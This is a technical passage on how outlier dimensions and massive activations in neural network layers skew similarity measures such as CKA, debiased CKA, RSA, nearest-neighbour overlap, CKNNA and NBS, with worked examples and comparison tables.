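Removing a fixed number of dimensions doesn't transfer well between models. Five dimensions are 0.65% of a layer in the smallest GPT-2 but 0.12% of a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and Macocco and colleagues found up to 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of larger models. As long as they report how many dimensions they removed, researchers can instead use a threshold on each dimension's share of the summed squared variance, which adapts to the layer.

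### What the removed dimensions do

A model may still need a dimension that has been removed from the comparison. Disabling two dimensions badly damaged BERT, and the student model trained by Yang and colleagues did worse when they left the largest dimensions out of its activation loss. If two models differ mainly in such a dimension, a score computed without it won't reflect a difference that affects their behavior.

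To help decide whether to leave a dimension out of the comparison, a researcher can replace it with its average value while the model runs. The average is a better match than zero because CKA ignores a dimension's mean. If the model's predictions hardly change, the dimension's variation mattered little on those inputs, and leaving it out is easy to defend. If the predictions get much worse, the researcher should report that dimension's similarity separately.

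Massive activations need a slightly different test because most of their variance comes from the contrast between first tokens and all the others. Replacing the values at every token with one overall average would destroy that contrast, which the model may need. Owen and colleagues' substitution in Mistral 7B, described earlier, preserves the contrast because it averages only the massive activations. It left perplexity unchanged, so excluding first tokens from CKA probably loses little information about how that model represents different texts.

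## Do debiased, rank-based or other measures fix it?

Debiased CKA corrects an error that comes from having few inputs and many dimensions. It doesn't change the weight of a high-variance dimension, so a score that depends on one outlier still depends on it after debiasing. Rank-based measures, neighbor-based measures and normalized Bures similarity (NBS) change the weighting, but each helps with only some kinds of outlier.

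### What debiasing corrects

The error comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Entry (*i*, *i*) is the squared length of row *i*, so it is positive in any representation. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated layers on 1,000 inputs, and each layer has 768 dimensions of variance 1. Each diagonal entry is about 768, so the products of the 1,000 matching diagonal entries sum to about 590 million. The other 999,000 products are negative as often as positive and sum to about zero, so the whole total comes from 0.1% of the entries. CKA normalizes this total by the one for a layer compared with itself, where the off-diagonal products add about 767 million. CKA is therefore about 590/(590 + 767), or 0.43.

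Le Song and colleagues derived an estimator in 2012 that avoids this. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, explain the principle: each term in the average should use any given input only once. The estimator starts from the uncentered Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. Let $k_i$ and $\ell_i$ be the sums of row *i* in these two matrices, and let $s_K$ and $s_L$ be the sums of all their entries. The estimator is then

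$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i+\frac{s_K\,s_L}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the work of centering. Debiased CKA is $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)$. It can be slightly negative.

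Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give exact chance levels for both versions. If a researcher shuffles one layer's inputs at random, ordinary CKA averages

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio measured on the same inputs. Debiased CKA averages exactly 0, with a typical size of 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

Standardization also makes the small-sample error worse because it shrinks outlier dimensions. Shrinking or removing an outlier raises the participation ratio and therefore, by the formula, the chance level.

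Applied to the three cases from earlier, debiasing gives:

| Comparison | Ordinary CKA, 1,000 inputs | Debiased CKA | Population CKA without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier, other dimensions unrelated | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Unrelated outliers, other dimensions identical | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1 |
| One dimension ten times larger in one layer | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1 |

In the second and third cases, debiasing moves the score further from the similarity of the other 767 dimensions. It is working correctly, because 0.07 and 0.30 are the population values of CKA, which include the outlier's effect.

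Another correction for chance compares the score with scores from shuffled inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* sets any score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to 0 and rescales the rest so that the maximum stays at 1. This correction works for any similarity measure, but shuffling also destroys the match between the two layers' outliers, so a shared outlier looks like genuine similarity. The score in the first case again stays at about 0.93.

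### Random matrices and shuffled brain data

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how misleading the small-sample error can be. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns. An approximation they quote gives 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed near 0 throughout, as did CKA with a simpler correction that only deletes the diagonals.

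They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. The fMRI comparison used 720 images and the MEG comparison used 1,854. For each comparison, they computed CKA with the real recordings, with the recordings shuffled across images, and with random numbers.

Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. It increased through the layers of both classifiers with both real and shuffled recordings, so the increase alone doesn't show which layers resemble the brain. The real fMRI scores were only slightly above the shuffled ones, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was 0 for shuffled and random data. It was slightly positive for the real fMRI data, but not for the real MEG data.

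Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly measures the general structure of brain data, regardless of which image caused which response. According to the chance formula, the average score after shuffling depends only on the two participation ratios and the number of inputs, so if it rises across layers, the layers' participation ratios are rising. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found a similar effect in language models, where adding noise to averaged token activations, or shuffling them, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. Noise spread evenly over all dimensions raises the participation ratio and therefore the chance level.

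These tests give good reason to use debiased CKA when there are few inputs, but none of them involved an outlier dimension, so they don't show whether the score reflects most of the dimensions.

### When neurons are a sample too

Debiased CKA is still too low when neuroscientists record only some of a region's neurons. Chun and colleagues trace this to the denominator, which compares a population with itself and so multiplies each recorded neuron's activity by its own. If $\gamma$ is a population's true participation ratio and *Q* the number of neurons recorded from it, debiased CKA is approximately the true value multiplied by

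$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}$$

When 200 neurons are recorded from each of two identical populations with a participation ratio of 300, the formula gives 0.40 instead of 1. The new estimator also removes the products of a neuron with itself, and in simulations it recovered the true value from small samples. It has to be computed from the activations because each entry of a Gram matrix is already a sum over neurons.

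Language-model researchers rarely need this correction. It would also work poorly for a random sample of a transformer's coordinates, because the approximation assumes that neurons have equal variance. A sample of 200 coordinates from the 768-dimension example has a 26% chance of including the outlier. The first case scores 0.98 if the sample includes the outlier in both layers, and 0 otherwise.

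### Debiased CKA in a study of distillation

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, used debiased linear CKA to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. They averaged the activations over each of 1,000 short stories, so each layer gave a matrix of 1,000 rows and 768 columns. When they matched layers by relative depth, CKA fell from 0.9998 in the early layers to 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 in the late ones. Matching layers by number pairs DistilGPT-2's last layer with one halfway through GPT-2, and CKA for that pair was only 0.314.

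Debiasing rules out pure chance as the explanation for a score of 0.314, which matters here because ordinary CKA can reach 0.43 for unrelated layers of this size.

Debiasing doesn't protect the scores from GPT-2's outliers, though, and the paper describes no other step to do so. The averages cover every token, presumably including the first, and the stories range from 64 to 256 tokens. As with other averaged activations, an extreme first token could produce a large dimension that varies with story length. The two models could easily share this dimension, since DistilGPT-2 started its training from copies of GPT-2's layers. If DistilGPT-2's last layer cancels the outlier but GPT-2's middle layer still has it, that could also partly explain the low score of 0.314. Leaving first tokens out of the averages would test both possibilities.

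The high scores are also weak evidence of similar ability. CKA between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 averaged 0.921 across layers matched by relative depth, but on a task that requires working out which of two people receives an object, GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%.

### Ranking the dissimilarities

Spearman-based RSA uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so how far apart the most distant pair of inputs is doesn't affect the score. This works well when the extreme distances involve only a few tokens. Suppose two unrelated layers share a dimension with the value 113 at first tokens, and texts are 128 tokens long. About 1.6% of pairs contain exactly one first token, and these pairs are the most distant in both layers. They dominate Pearson-based RSA, which gives 0.998. In Spearman-based RSA, they only take the top ranks in both layers, and the score is about 0.05.

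It works much less well for a dimension that varies on every token. In the 768-dimension example, the outlier adds an average of 200 to the squared distance between two inputs, while the combined contribution of the other 767 dimensions has a standard deviation of 78. The outlier therefore largely determines the order of the distances as well as their size.

For Gaussian activations, switching from Pearson to Spearman changes the scores for the three cases from 0.93, 0.07 and 0.30 to about 0.75, 0.20 and 0.47. This improves all three scores, but the layers in the first case still look similar even though 767 of their 768 dimensions are unrelated.

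On real data, switching from Pearson to Spearman often makes little difference, as in the brain comparisons described earlier. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. The average similarities of model pairs were highly correlated across linear CKA, CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel and Spearman-based RSA. This suggests that the ranking of model pairs by similarity doesn't depend much on the measure. But it doesn't rule out an effect of outlier dimensions, because a dimension that varies on all inputs can affect all three measures in the same direction.

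### Ranking values within each vector

Another option is to replace the 768 values in each activation vector with their ranks before computing CKA. The outlier's value can then be at most 768, however extreme it was originally.

In the example, an ordinary dimension's ranks are spread evenly between 1 and 768, while the outlier's are usually near one end. Ranking reduces the outlier's variance from 100 times that of an ordinary dimension to 2.7 times, and its CKA weight from 93% to 1%. The three cases score 0.01, 0.99 and 1.00, almost the same as without the outlier. An extreme value at first tokens also loses nearly all its influence, because it changes only a few of that dimension's ranks.

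This method has the same main weakness as standardization, which is that it depends on the coordinates. If the outlier direction is spread over all dimensions, with positive values in half and negative values in the rest, no single value is extreme and the first case still scores about 0.9. Ranking also discards variation in any dimension that is always the largest. A dimension with a mean of 180 would have rank 768 for every input, even if its small changes carried information.

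### Nearest neighbors

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) finds each input's *k* nearest neighbors in each of the two representations. The score is the fraction of neighbors that the representations share, averaged over inputs. With *n* inputs, unrelated representations score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, whatever their width.

Two inputs can be close only if they have similar values in the outlier dimension, but many inputs do, and the other dimensions determine which of those are closest. With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, the first case scores roughly 0.03, only slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. The outlier's standard deviation would have to be several hundred, instead of 10, for it to determine the neighbors almost alone. Massive activations at first tokens also have little effect.

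Neighbor overlap works less well when the layers do not share the outliers. In the second case, neighbors in each layer must have similar values on that layer's outlier dimension, which is unrelated to the other layer's. The score is roughly 0.3, although 767 dimensions are identical. The third case scores roughly 0.4. A single dimension can therefore still cause low neighbor overlap.

Shi and colleagues also point out that any change that stretches distances but keeps their order leaves every neighbor list the same, yet can lower CKA. Neighbor overlap therefore can't show whether the distances between inputs are similar in two models. It also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, extended a comparison of image and language models from 1,024 pairs to a million and found that overlap increased less with language-model performance. Overlap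 also fell, which Shi and colleagues attribute at least partly to scale, since an input's ten nearest neighbors are much closer among a million inputs than among a thousand.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that models become more alike as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reported that, after correction for chance, this trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar global measures but remained for neighbor overlap, a local measure. Shi and colleagues dispute part of that conclusion. *Revisiting* corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the layers with the largest participation ratios set the chance level. In the LLaMA-1 models, this correction changed the CKA trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when CKA was measured at a fixed middle or last layer.

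These studies do not isolate the effect of outlier dimensions. Koepke and colleagues also clamp features at the 0.95 quantile before finding neighbors, so their results reflect both the clamping and the use of neighbor overlap as the measure.

### CKNNA

Huh and colleagues also introduced centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), a measure between CKA and neighbor overlap. Like CKA, it multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices, but only for pairs in which one input is among the other's *k* nearest neighbors in both representations. When *k* covers all the inputs, CKNNA becomes CKA. Huh and colleagues found that the alignment between image and language models was more pronounced at small *k*.

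CKNNA restricts which pairs count but doesn't limit each pair's weight, so an outlier can still dominate. Suppose two otherwise unrelated layers both have the value 113 in one dimension for the same 8 of 1,000 tokens, all of them first tokens. These tokens are neighbors of one another in both layers, and each of their 56 ordered pairs has a Gram entry of about 12,600, compared with about 60 for ordinary neighbors. The layers would have a CKNNA above 0.99, although their neighbor overlap would be about 0.02.

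This assumes that the normalization uses each layer's own neighbors. The formula printed in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses the pairs shared by both layers in every term. Taken literally, it would give a high score even to unrelated layers, because the Gram entries of near neighbors are almost always positive.

Shenfeld and colleagues used CKNNA to compare a language model with fine-tuned versions of itself on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both versions did about equally well on the new task. An outlier dimension that changed only during supervised fine-tuning could explain the gap, but one that stayed the same in both versions would not easily do so, because it could raise both scores. The two versions also differed in how much performance they lost on unrelated benchmarks,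 which supports the conclusion that the two methods changed the model by different amounts, without relying on CKNNA.

The choice of *k* may affect how models rank less than it affects their scores. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) varied *k* from 2 to 2,500 on 50,000 inputs. CKNNA rose steadily, but the order of the models stayed mostly the same.

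### Gentler weighting

NBS, as described earlier, doesn't square the variances. On the three cases, CKA, NBS and the rescaled Procrustes angle that Cloos and colleagues tested give:

| Comparison | CKA | NBS | Rescaled Procrustes angle | Any of them without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier, other dimensions unrelated | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Unrelated outliers, other dimensions identical | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1 |
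| One dimension ten times larger in one layer | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 |

The improvement is large because the outlier has only 11.5% of the variance, which is also its NBS weight. The measure therefore fails when the outlier has most of the variance. In the example, the outlier reaches half the NBS weight at a standard deviation of about 28, compared with 5.3 for CKA. Widening the layer to 4,096 dimensions helps NBS more than CKA, raising these thresholds to 64 and 8 respectively.

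Some language models are well past that point, including the three in which Li and Subramani found one component with at least 90% of a middle layer's variance. Two such layers that shared only this component would have an NBS of at least 0.9. NBS would be little better than CKA for these layers unless the researcher also removed the component or the tokens that produce it.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that if CKA is close enough to 1, the Procrustes error must be small. With a strong outlier, even 0.995 is not close enough. In the example, a shared outlier with a standard deviation of 20 gives a CKA of 0.995 but an NBS of only 0.34. The proof is therefore compatible with experiments on synthetic data in which Cloos and colleagues found that, for one set of monkey recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

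A researcher who switches measures must also relearn what counts as a high score. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which synthetic data first carried most of the task information in the real recordings. For a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. A good Procrustes score was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another.

Having few inputs also inflates NBS more than CKA. For two unrelated layers with 768 equally variable dimensions each and 10,000 inputs, ordinary CKA is about 0.07 and NBS is about 0.23. The debiased estimator above doesn't apply to NBS, but the comparison with shuffled inputs does.

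### Other kernels

A Gaussian (RBF) kernel limits the effect of extreme distances, because the similarity of two inputs can't fall below 0. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, the score for two layers that share only a first-token outlier falls from 0.91 to about 0.4. The outlier that varies on all tokens keeps nearly all its influence, because squared distances in that example vary by only about 17% around their mean, and the kernel is almost linear over that range.

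A narrower kernel looks more local but can fail in a different way. At 0.2 times the median distance, a typical pair has a similarity of e<sup>−12.5</sup>, or about 0.000004, while each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. In the 768-dimension example, the kernel matrix is then nearly diagonal, so ordinary CKA is close to 1 for any two layers. A narrow kernel therefore always needs debiasing. A cosine kernel is equivalent to the row scaling described in the previous section and has the same limits.

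### Comparing the measures

The first two columns of scores compare layers that share one outlier and are otherwise unrelated, so the ideal score is 0. The outlier varies on all tokens in the first column and is 113 at first tokens in the second. The neighbor measures use 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, and their scores are rough estimates.

| Measure | Outlier dimension | Outlying tokens | Few inputs | Depends on the basis? |
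|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.93 | 0.91 | Too high | No |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.93 | 0.91 | Corrected | No |
| Pearson RSA, squared Euclidean distance | 0.93 | 1.00 | Averages 0 for shuffled inputs | No |
| Spearman RSA, squared Euclidean distance | 0.75 | 0.05 | Averages 0 for shuffled inputs | No |
| CKA on ranks within each vector | 0.01 | 0.00 | Too high unless debiased | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap | 0.03 | 0.02 | Known chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1) | No |
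| CKNNA | 0.1 | Above 0.99 | Low chance level at small *k* | No |
| NBS | 0.12 | 0.11 | Too high, more so than CKA | No |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel at the median distance | 0.9 | 0.4 | Too high unless debiased | No |
| CKA, cosine kernel | 0.90 | 0.04 | Too high unless debiased | No |
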